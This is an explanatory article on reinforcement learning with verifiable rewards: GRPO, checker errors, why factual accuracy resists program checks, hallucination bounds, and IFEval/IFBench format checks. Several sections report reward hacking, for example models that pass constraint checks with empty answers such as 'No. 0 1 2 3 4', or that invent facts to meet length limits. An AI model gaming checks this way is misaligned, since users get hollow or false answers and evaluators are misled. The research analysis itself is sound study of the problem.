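# The limits of verifiable rewards in language model training: what code can check in an answer, and why factual accuracy is different

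## How a program's verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program might compare the final number in a solution with a stored answer, or run generated code against a set of tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach to training models that reason at length. The method works where a program can distinguish good answers from bad ones. It is difficult to use for factual accuracy mainly because a program usually can't determine whether a sentence about the world is true just by inspecting the sentence.

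### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same pretrained model, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

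Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write example answers and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. This trains the model to imitate the examples, but never shows it a bad answer as something to avoid.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole response, something assigns it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because training changes the probability of each possible response.

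For several years the reward mostly came from a second neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the policy trains against the reward model's score. This method can handle requests that no simple rule could grade, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost, where a grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. But the reward model only approximates human preference, and some of its scores are wrong. With enough training, a policy will often produce responses that score well but aren't good, which is known as reward hacking. The usual way to limit this is to penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model.

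### A program in place of the reward model

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 10 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. They chose 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it. Such a function is a checker, which many papers call a "verifier". A checker can be an ordinary program with fixed rules (a rule-based checker) or a language model that grades the response (an LLM judge).

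Their training set held just under 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems from two public datasets, GSM8K and MATH. For these, the checker extracted the final answer and compared it with a reference answer, which was stored in advance and which the designers took to be correct. The other half were ordinary requests with a constraint on the form of the response, and each type of constraint had its own small checking function. So checks on form were part of RLVR when the name was first used.

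The mixture also explains the name. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits math problems, which have one true answer to store, but many programs can pass the same test and many texts can satisfy the same constraint. "Verifiable" covers all three cases. The idea was older than the name. Several groups had trained models on the correctness of their math answers in 2022 and 2023, though on a smaller scale or with some loss of the model's other abilities.

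At the largest model size, the RLVR stage raised the score on the MATH test, which the team had targeted, from 59.9 to 67.3, while the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 97.2 to 95.9. In smaller experiments, Lambert and colleagues found that training on a checkable task always improved performance on that task but did not always raise the average across all their tests. They also found that using the checker's verdict alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to it.

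RLVR became widely known in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer or working code and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

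Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in long training runs. When they later built the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1, they needed a reward model for open-ended requests. They used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. They said that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and they left the problem open.

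People like program-computed rewards because they are cheap, repeatable, and don't require anyone to label the responses. Cost matters because training can require millions of scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million scored responses. A deterministic program gives the same text the same score every time, and an engineer can trace a strange verdict to a line of code. Someone still has to write the reference answers and tests, but only once per question, and the checker can then grade any number of attempts.

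The method is also popular because many researchers have assumed that such rewards are hard to game, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Most of the survey argues against that assumption.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

A verdict of "pass" means little without a baseline, so training needs an estimate of how well the policy normally does on that question. If the policy passes every time, it learns nothing from another pass, but if it passes one time in fifty, it can learn from the response that passed.

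Tülu 3 used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from yet another neural network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the coming reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. (*DeepSeekMath* still took its scores from a learned reward model; the pairing with rule-based checkers came to prominence with DeepSeek-R1, which sampled 16 responses per question.) Each response with reward *r* then gets an advantage *A*:

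*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The group mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two passing responses and lowers that of the other six, in proportion to these numbers. The objective stops rewarding further change once a probability has moved past a set ratio, and a KL penalty, if the designers keep one, discourages drift from a reference model.

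The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Responses that pass | Advantage of each passing response | Advantage of each failing response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes get the strongest push up, and rare failures the strongest push down. When all eight agree there is no difference to learn from, and the question contributes nothing. For this reason, Lambert reports, many teams keep only questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. (Some later variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

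The absolute size of the reward also drops out. A pass worth 10 and a pass worth 1 produce identical advantages because the division cancels the scale, so only differences within the group matter. When a reward scores both the answer and the formatting tags, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, any difference in reward within a group of wrong answers comes from the tags, and the reward trains only formatting.

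### What passes gets stronger

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the checker returns one verdict per response. Lambert's book includes the example of a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match. Suppose a response reaches 77 correctly but then adds that 1 is also prime, which is false. The response passes, so the tokens in the false remark get the same advantage as those in the correct arithmetic.

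In practice, much of this effect cancels out. If false remarks are as common in failing responses as in passing ones, the updates that encourage them roughly offset those that discourage them over many groups, and training neither teaches the habit nor removes it. Training does teach the habit when falsehoods help responses pass. Suppose the checker requires at least 300 words about an obscure person, but the policy can write only 100 accurate words. Responses that invent the rest pass and those that stop at 100 fail, so the update strengthens invention even though the program is working as designed.

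Two responses in the same group with the same reward get the same advantage, even if they differ in other ways. A quality that the checker doesn't measure can therefore influence the update only if it happens to correlate with something the checker does measure. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". *DeepSeekMath* had already acknowledged that training methods of this kind "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and proposed research into algorithms that tolerate a noisy one.

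Some evidence also suggests that the update mostly reinforces what the policy can already do. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning made the answer that a majority of samples agreed on correct more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of many samples was right. This is limited evidence from one fairly small model in early 2024, but it is consistent with how GRPO works, since GRPO can reward a correct response only after the policy has produced one.

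### Wrong verdicts and untrue statements

A checker can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. For example, a program that compares answers as strings of characters will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2", even though the two are equal.

Both terms depend on what the designer means by "right". Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if the designer wanted correct answers, and a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. The checker's output is the same either way, so anyone who reports its error rate has to say first what it was meant to check.

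GRPO can't discount a wrong verdict. In the group where two of eight passed, if one of the passes was a mistake, the wrong response gets the same +1.73 advantage as the right one. The table above also suggests that a single error has the most effect when the other seven verdicts are all the same. If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, the group should have no effect, but one false positive reinforces a wrong answer with an advantage of +2.65. Similarly, one false negative on an easy question that the policy always gets right penalizes a right answer with an advantage of −2.65.

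Hallucination is a different kind of error, made by the policy. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that the sources supplied to the model do not support. A statement can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not the other. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly gives the year as 1931. A summary that repeats 1931 is faithful, meaning that the supplied source supports it, even though the date is wrong. If the summary gives 1932 instead, it is true but unfaithful. A designer who wants to reward "no hallucinations" has to choose which of these summaries should pass.

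The choice also determines what information the checker needs. To judge faithfulness, it needs the article and the summary, which are both available during training, although comparing their meanings is harder than comparing strings. To judge truth, it needs the date the bridge opened, which appears in neither the user's request nor the article, so someone has to supply it as a reference answer or as a source the checker can look up. A program that only counts the words in the two summaries will pass both or fail both, and GRPO will then give them the same advantage.

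## Deciding which requirements a program can check

The two summaries of the Sydney Harbour Bridge article suggest a way to sort requirements in general, by what a checker needs besides the response to decide whether the response passes. Some requirements need nothing else, and an ordinary program can check them with little computation. Others need a stored answer, a source that somebody has to interpret, or a judgment that only people can supply.

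### Sorting by what the checker needs

Most requests combine several requirements, so the first step is to split them up. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a training method for instructions that have no exact checker, turns each prompt into a list of criteria and has a language model judge them one at a time. A single verdict on the whole response can't show that it met some requirements and failed others. Splitting also helps when choosing a checker, because a seemingly simple requirement may have one part a program can check and another it can't.

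Each requirement then goes into one of these groups:

- Length, format and required keywords need nothing besides the response. A program can count words or match patterns.
- A math problem, or a short question with one answer, needs a reference answer.
- Code needs an execution environment, which is a place to run the program together with tests to run on it.
- The existence of something, such as a cited book or a court case, needs a register, meaning an authoritative list where a program can look it up.
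- Factual statements in free text need outside evidence, plus something that can interpret both the statement and the evidence.
- Tone, relevance and helpfulness need a human standard, which comes either from people directly or from a model trained on their judgments.
- Honesty needs information about what the model believes.

Training systems often sort tasks by the tool used to check the answers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for problems with a single deterministic answer, a sandbox for code, and learned reward models for the rest. The rest includes math and science problems whose answers can be written in several ways, so a trained model judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. A rule-based checker may therefore be inadequate even when a reference answer is available.

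### Sorting one request

A user might ask a model, "In under 150 words and three bullet points, say who Leon Wildes was and cite two sources." Wildes (1933–2024) was a New York immigration lawyer, best known for defending John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s. The question about Wildes comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), who trained models at Meta to write accurate long answers. In an early experiment, their model gave a response that was nearly all true but barely answered the question. It said that Wildes was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

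A program can check the word limit and the bullet points from the response alone. "Cite two sources" combines three requirements. A program can check that the response contains two citations, and it can look up the cited works in a register to see whether they exist, but someone has to read the works to find out whether they support what the response says. TheWrap's obituary *Leon Wildes, Immigration Lawyer Who Defended John Lennon in 1970s Deportation Case* mentions a book that Wildes published about the case in 2016. A response could cite this book, with the correct title and year, for a claim that appears nowhere in it.

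| What the checker needs besides the response | Requirements in the Wildes request | Possible checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 150 words; three bullet points; two citations present | Rule-based program |
| A reference answer | None as worded ("In what year did he die?" would go here) | Rule-based program, if the answer has a fixed format |
| An execution environment | None (a request for working code would go here) | Program that runs tests |
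| A register | Both cited works exist | Program that looks them up |
| Outside evidence and interpretation | The statements about Wildes are true; the cited works support them | Person, or LLM judge with access to sources |
| A human standard | The response is about Wildes and includes what matters most | Person, or model trained on people's judgments |
| The model's beliefs | The model believes what it states | None that reads only the response |

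A designer can sometimes make a requirement much easier to check by rewording the request. "Say who Leon Wildes was" has countless true answers, while "In what year did Leon Wildes die?" has one short answer that a program can store. However, the reworded question covers only a small part of what the user wanted to know.

Honesty has its own row because it depends on what the model believes, which even a perfect record of Wildes's life would not show. A model that learned the wrong year of death and repeats it is honest but mistaken. A model that gives a year it doesn't believe is dishonest, even if that year is right, perhaps because the answer earned more reward in training. Evidence about belief has to come from the model itself, for example from its answers to the same question in other contexts.

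### Why the text alone cannot establish truth

Suppose a correct biography says that Wildes died on January 8, 2024, and someone changes the year to 2023. The word count, number of bullet points, citations and date format stay the same, so a checker that relies only on features like these can't tell the two versions apart.

A programmer could write a rule that accepts either "2024" or "2023" and rejects the other, but would have to know which year is correct. Suppose the same biography were written in two possible worlds, one in which Wildes died in 2024 and one in which he died in 2023. A program that reads only the text must return the same verdict in both worlds, even though the biography is true in only one. The information needed for a correct verdict has to come from outside the text, even if a programmer has stored it in the program.

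A program can sometimes detect a factual error from the text alone, though. An April 2024 copy of Leon Wildes's entry in LittleSis, a public database of influential people, gave his date of death as "Monday January 8 2023". That day was a Sunday, so a program with a calendar could reject the date without any information about Wildes. But it would accept "Sunday January 8 2023", which is also false.

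*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "one-sided verifiability" for cases where failing a check is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing it proves little. In one of the paper's experiments, a program checked answers to logic puzzles only for the required format and permitted values. It never rejected a correct answer, but 73% of the answers it accepted from a 4-billion-parameter model were wrong, as were 77.5% of those from an 8-billion-parameter model.

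GRPO would mostly reinforce wrong answers in this setting, so Xu and colleagues built a training method that makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. With this method, the smaller model solved 79% of the puzzles in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 74% after GRPO and 71% before training. Partial checks can therefore be useful in training, as long as the designer doesn't treat a pass as proof that an answer is correct.

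False statements are hard to detect from style alone. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) added and removed words such as "not" in *New York Times* articles, then trained a neural classifier to distinguish the altered articles from ordinary ones. It was right 53% of the time with two changes per article, compared with 50% for guessing, and 65% with ten changes. It reached 71% on true and false sentences written by a language model, so style does carry some information. A current model would probably score higher, but partly because it could use facts learned in training as well as the text itself.

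### Three obstacles to checking facts

Checking facts in free text is difficult for three separate reasons, and a solution to one of them can leave the others untouched.

The most obvious reason a program can't check a requirement is that it lacks the necessary facts. Without a record of when Wildes died, it can't check the date of death in an answer, however well it parses the sentence.

Free wording is another difficulty. Even if the program has the facts, it must work out what the response claims. It can easily match "Wildes died in January 2024" with a record, but not "Lennon's lawyer outlived him by four decades." Some phrases don't make one definite claim. TheWrap says the Lennon case lasted nearly four years, while LittleSis describes a five-year period. Both might be reasonable, depending on when one starts counting and whether the case ended with the appeals court's decision in October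 1975 or Lennon's green card in 1976. A program that compares "four" with "five" will still find a contradiction.

Finally, some questions have no settled or stable answer. When Wildes died, one of his sons was the mayor of Englewood, New Jersey, and a response that calls the son the mayor will become false when he leaves office. *In Memoriam*, a notice from Wildes & Weinberg, the firm that Wildes founded, calls the firm the premier immigration boutique in the country, which is a matter of opinion. Other questions are too vague to answer without more context. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different answers, all confident and wrong. A good assistant would have said that it didn't know or asked for context. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*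 (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated and conflicting information among the causes of hallucination, and a checker that draws on the same kinds of sources will have the same problem.

### Would a complete table of facts be enough?

A program with a complete table of facts can use ordinary code to check whether answers to short questions are true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes factual question answering in a list of verifiable domains, with a database lookup as the check. If the question is what year Wildes died and the policy has to answer with four digits, the program only needs to compare those digits with the table.

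But the table solves only the problem of missing facts. To check the sentence about Lennon's lawyer, the program has to recognize that it refers to Wildes, find two dates of death, subtract one from the other, and decide whether 43 years counts as "four decades". A language model could do this, and current tools for checking long answers use one to compare each claim with search results. But the checker is then no longer rule-based, and it can misread the response or the evidence. Chen and colleagues also warn against using an LLM judge without such evidence, because judges hallucinate too. Or the designer could require the policy to fill in fixed fields, such as a name and a date of death. This avoids the problem of wording, but the user no longer gets free text.

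The table doesn't help with unsettled questions either. Someone would have to choose a single length for the Lennon case, no entry could establish that a firm was the best in the country, and the entry for a current mayor would eventually go out of date.

Real tables are also less reliable than the one in the objection. The LittleSis entry had the wrong year for his death, which the notice from Wildes & Weinberg confirms was in 2024. A checker that relied on that database would reject the right year and accept the wrong one, and GRPO would train the policy to repeat the mistake. Real tables also have gaps, so a claim with no entry might be false, or it might be true but unrecorded.

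### Why birthdays are harder than spelling

A language model faces a similar problem when it writes. In the same paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues proved that generating valid text is at least as hard, in a specific sense, as distinguishing valid text from errors.

They consider a finite set of plausible texts, of which |*V*| are valid and |*E*| contain errors. The pretraining data includes only valid texts. They then define a classification test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The language model serves as the classifier, and a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Let *err* be the probability that the model generates an error, and let *err*<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of test items that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands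 for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification. If the model rates a false text above the threshold, it generates that text with probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice what the text adds to the classification error. If the model rates valid texts below the threshold, a calibrated model must place a matching amount of its own probability on texts below the threshold. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this can be on valid texts, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest must be on false texts.

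Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Every date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

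Spelling is different because it has patterns that a model can learn from some words and apply to others. The classification error can therefore be small, and the theorem does not force the model to make many mistakes. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a million known birthdays reveal nothing about the next one. (What is hard for a language model can still be easy for a program. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letters in a word, which models find difficult because they process text as tokens.)

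The inequality holds for any language model trained on error-free data, but it is informative only if |*V*|/|*E*| and *δ* are small. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The second is usually small after pretraining, because predicting the next token well encourages calibration, but later training can change this. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated, since it should not hallucinate. The theorem therefore helps explain why pretrained models hallucinate, but it does not imply that every model must. The earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), adds that the analysis also covers models that reason or search. Search can still reduce errors, since a model that looks up birthdays will be better at classifying them as right or wrong.

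Another theorem in the *Nature* paper shows that a pretrained model's error rate on facts that have no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the pretraining data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model could memorize the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their share estimates how much the data left out, based on Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the data.

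The figure of 20% is approximate. With at least 99% probability, the full bound is:

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with *s* at 20%, the bound before subtracting *δ* is about 19% with a billion examples and below 8% with a million. The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random and independently of the others and can be written in only one way. These assumptions exclude varied wording and unsettled questions, so in this model missing facts are enough to cause the errors.

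Calibration makes a large difference in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, but it suggests that the hallucination rate for such models in the birthday example may be closer to 10% than 20%. They also reduced hallucination by roughly 40% in a small fine-tuned language model by repeating 5% of the training examples late in training to make the model overconfident about them.

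Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied an earlier version of the theory and showed that more training data alone can't eliminate hallucination if the model still generates statements outside that data. In their framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, whether or not it is true.

The reasoning behind the bound for facts without patterns also applies to checkers. The key step in the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is that a trained model can't depend on answers it never saw. The proof can therefore treat a person's birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. Whatever rule the classifier has learned, it will on average get half of the test wrong. Accepting every date means accepting all the errors, and the more dates it rejects, the more likely it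 is to reject the right one. An LLM judge that has no access to sources and never saw the birthday is in the same position, and if it learned from similar data to the policy, it will tend to lack the same rare facts.

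## Writing format and length checks, and training on them

Format and length checks like those in the Wildes request take only a few lines of code. But the designer still has to define exactly what the program counts, and a policy can learn to pass the check without answering the question.

### Four small checks

The Python functions below check the word limit and the bullet points in the Wildes request. They also check two other common constraints: that a keyword appears at least twice and that the answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.

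```python
import json, re

def words(text):
    return re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower())

def under_150_words(text):
    return 0 < len(words(text)) < 150

def three_bullets(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"^\s*[*-]\s", text, re.MULTILINE)) == 3

def names_lennon_twice(text):
    return words(text).count("lennon") >= 2

def valid_json(text):
    try:
        json.loads(text)
        return True
    except ValueError:
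        return False
```

The `words` function converts the text to lowercase and splits it into runs of letters, digits and underscores. The bullet check counts lines that start with an asterisk or a hyphen followed by a space. The JSON check passes the text to a standard parser and returns false if parsing fails.

All four checks can give wrong results. The bullet check rejects a list that uses "•", and it counts the line "* * *", a common divider between paragraphs, as a bullet. The keyword check accepts "Lennon Lennon" as a complete answer. The JSON check accepts `{}`, which is valid but empty, and rejects a correct file if the model writes "Here is the file:" above it.

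The zero in `under_150_words` prevents an empty response from passing, since it also has fewer than 150 words. Liquid AI, a language model developer, similarly counts an empty response as failing every constraint when it scores one instruction-following test. Its scorer also removes the model's reasoning first so that it checks only the final answer.

### What counts as a word or a sentence

The sentence "Wildes (1933–2024) was a well-known lawyer" has six words if the program splits it at spaces, but eight if it uses the `words` function, which separates the two years and splits "well-known". The function also counts "don't" as two words. An answer close to the limit could therefore pass under one definition and fail under the other, and the user who asked for "under 150 words" probably had neither in mind.

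Developers can settle such questions with unit tests, which compare a function's output with the output they want. In Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), the sentence "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." must count as six words. Another test contains two sentences, which mention "the U.S.A", "Ph.D. students" and "a .com website". A program that splits this text at every period produces seven pieces. One that splits only at periods followed by a space or the end of the text still produces three, because it breaks the text after "Ph.D."

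An exception for abbreviations fixes this case but causes a different error. In "She has a Ph.D. He doesn't", the second period in "Ph.D." is part of the abbreviation and also ends the sentence, so a program that never splits after "Ph.D." will count one sentence instead of two. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter for the prompts in the training set.

### IFEval and its two ways of scoring

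Google's tests are part of the code for IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, JSON output and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues added one to three constraints to each basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

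Many of the constraints define their own terms. A prompt for four paragraphs may also specify a divider to put between them, so the program can count dividers instead of identifying paragraphs. This makes the check more reliable, but few users would write such a request.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically". In their example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the last five words in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the exact match, so the program rejects the email, although most users would accept it.

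"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" reports two scores. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score also checks seven edited versions, made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any of the eight versions passes. Removing the first line allows for openings such as "Sure, here it is:". GPT-4, tested in November 2023, met all the constraints on 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

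They point out that loose scoring also adds false positives. Suppose the limit is 100 words and a response has 140, of which 50 are in the first line. Without that line it has 90 words, so it passes. This might be acceptable in a test, but in training it would reward a policy for putting its surplus text in the first or last line. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) used IFEval's strict checks as a reward to train the reasoning model described in *AM-Thinking-v1*. A response scored 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

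The example from Ji and colleagues also shows that a check can be stricter than the request. The user requests tips on managing stress with "at least 3 bullet points", and the checker is given the number 3. But IFEval's bullet check passes only responses with exactly the given number of bullets. If Ji and colleagues used the check unchanged, a response with four bullets would satisfy the request but score 0.

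### IFBench and overfitting to IFEval

IFEval soon became too easy to show differences between the best models, and some models with only two billion parameters now score above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores reflect a general skill. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, some of which came from people who use language models. They attached most of the constraints to real, previously unreleased user requests, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

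Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints instead of how to follow constraints in general. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence for this, though, because many of the new constraints are also harder, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

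The training experiments are more convincing. In one, a model trained on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So the model had partly learned to handle particular numbers, and training on more varied numbers helped.

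In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten variants of each IFEval prompt, with new wording, an extra constraint or a different number, and gave credit only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5 had passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%. The weakest model's score fell by 61.8%.

These drops don't necessarily mean that the models had memorized IFEval's wording, because a model that fails 4.1% of prompts at random would pass ten in a row only about 66% of the time. Still, Dong and colleagues show that a single IFEval score overstates how often a model will satisfy a user who repeatedly makes similar requests.

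Models are now getting better at IFBench too. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The score alone can't show how much of this improvement comes from training on similar constraints.

### Training on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also used such checks for training, in a method they called IF-RLVR (IF stands for "instruction following"). They wrote 29 further constraints, combined them with IFEval's 25, and added up to six at a time to ordinary requests. A program checked each constraint, and they used GRPO to train the policy on the total score. Training on several constraints at once worked better than training on one, even though prompts in IFBench have at most two.

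Adding up the scores gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing reward that Ji and colleagues used. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and no response in the group meets all of them. An all-or-nothing reward gives every response 0, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. With partial credit, a response that meets four constraints gets a higher advantage than one that meets two. But a policy can get most of the reward by meeting the easy constraints and ignoring the hard one.

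The main experiment started from a version of Tülu 3 8B that had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, but not yet through RLVR. The results also include AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of another model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
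| Starting model (Tülu 3 8B after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released Tülu 3 8B, for comparison | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Starting model after IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The paper's introduction describes the gains differently, as 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. Those starting figures belong to the released Tülu 3, which was not the starting point for this training. The trained model's final IFBench score is 44.6 in all three tables that include it, and one of those tables gives 45.9 for a different model, based on Qwen2.5. From the actual starting point, the gains were 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench.

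Over the same training, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary requests, fell by 12.2 points, more than a third of its original value. Its scores on math and general knowledge fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

One of the paper's example prompts is a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit, with added constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model's response only repeats the required words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. A program could have compared the response with a stored correct answer (a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan), but the reward covered only the constraints.

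*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives results from a much larger training run. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 34.4 on IFBench and 78.6 on AlpacaEval. After 750 steps of RLVR the scores were 47.6 and 74.2, and after 2,300 steps they were 68.1 and 69.1. This training also included math, code and other tasks, so the format rewards may not have caused the drop in the AlpacaEval score. The 7-billion-parameter model's IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1.

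### Passing with an empty answer

AlpacaEval uses requests without added constraints. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined constrained answers, scoring each IFBench response twice. A program measured constraint satisfaction, and LLM judges, ignoring the constraint, rated from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the request. They call the second score response quality.

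In the most striking example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a substantial explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the response, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00. Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses.

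Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be worse, and a user who asks for one has accepted that. The effect of training is therefore clearer when the same model answers the same constrained prompts before and after training. Yoon and colleagues made this comparison with three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, each pair containing a model after DPO and the same model after RLVR. In every pair, the RLVR model satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. These models were trained on the same mixture of tasks described earlier, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the format rewards either.

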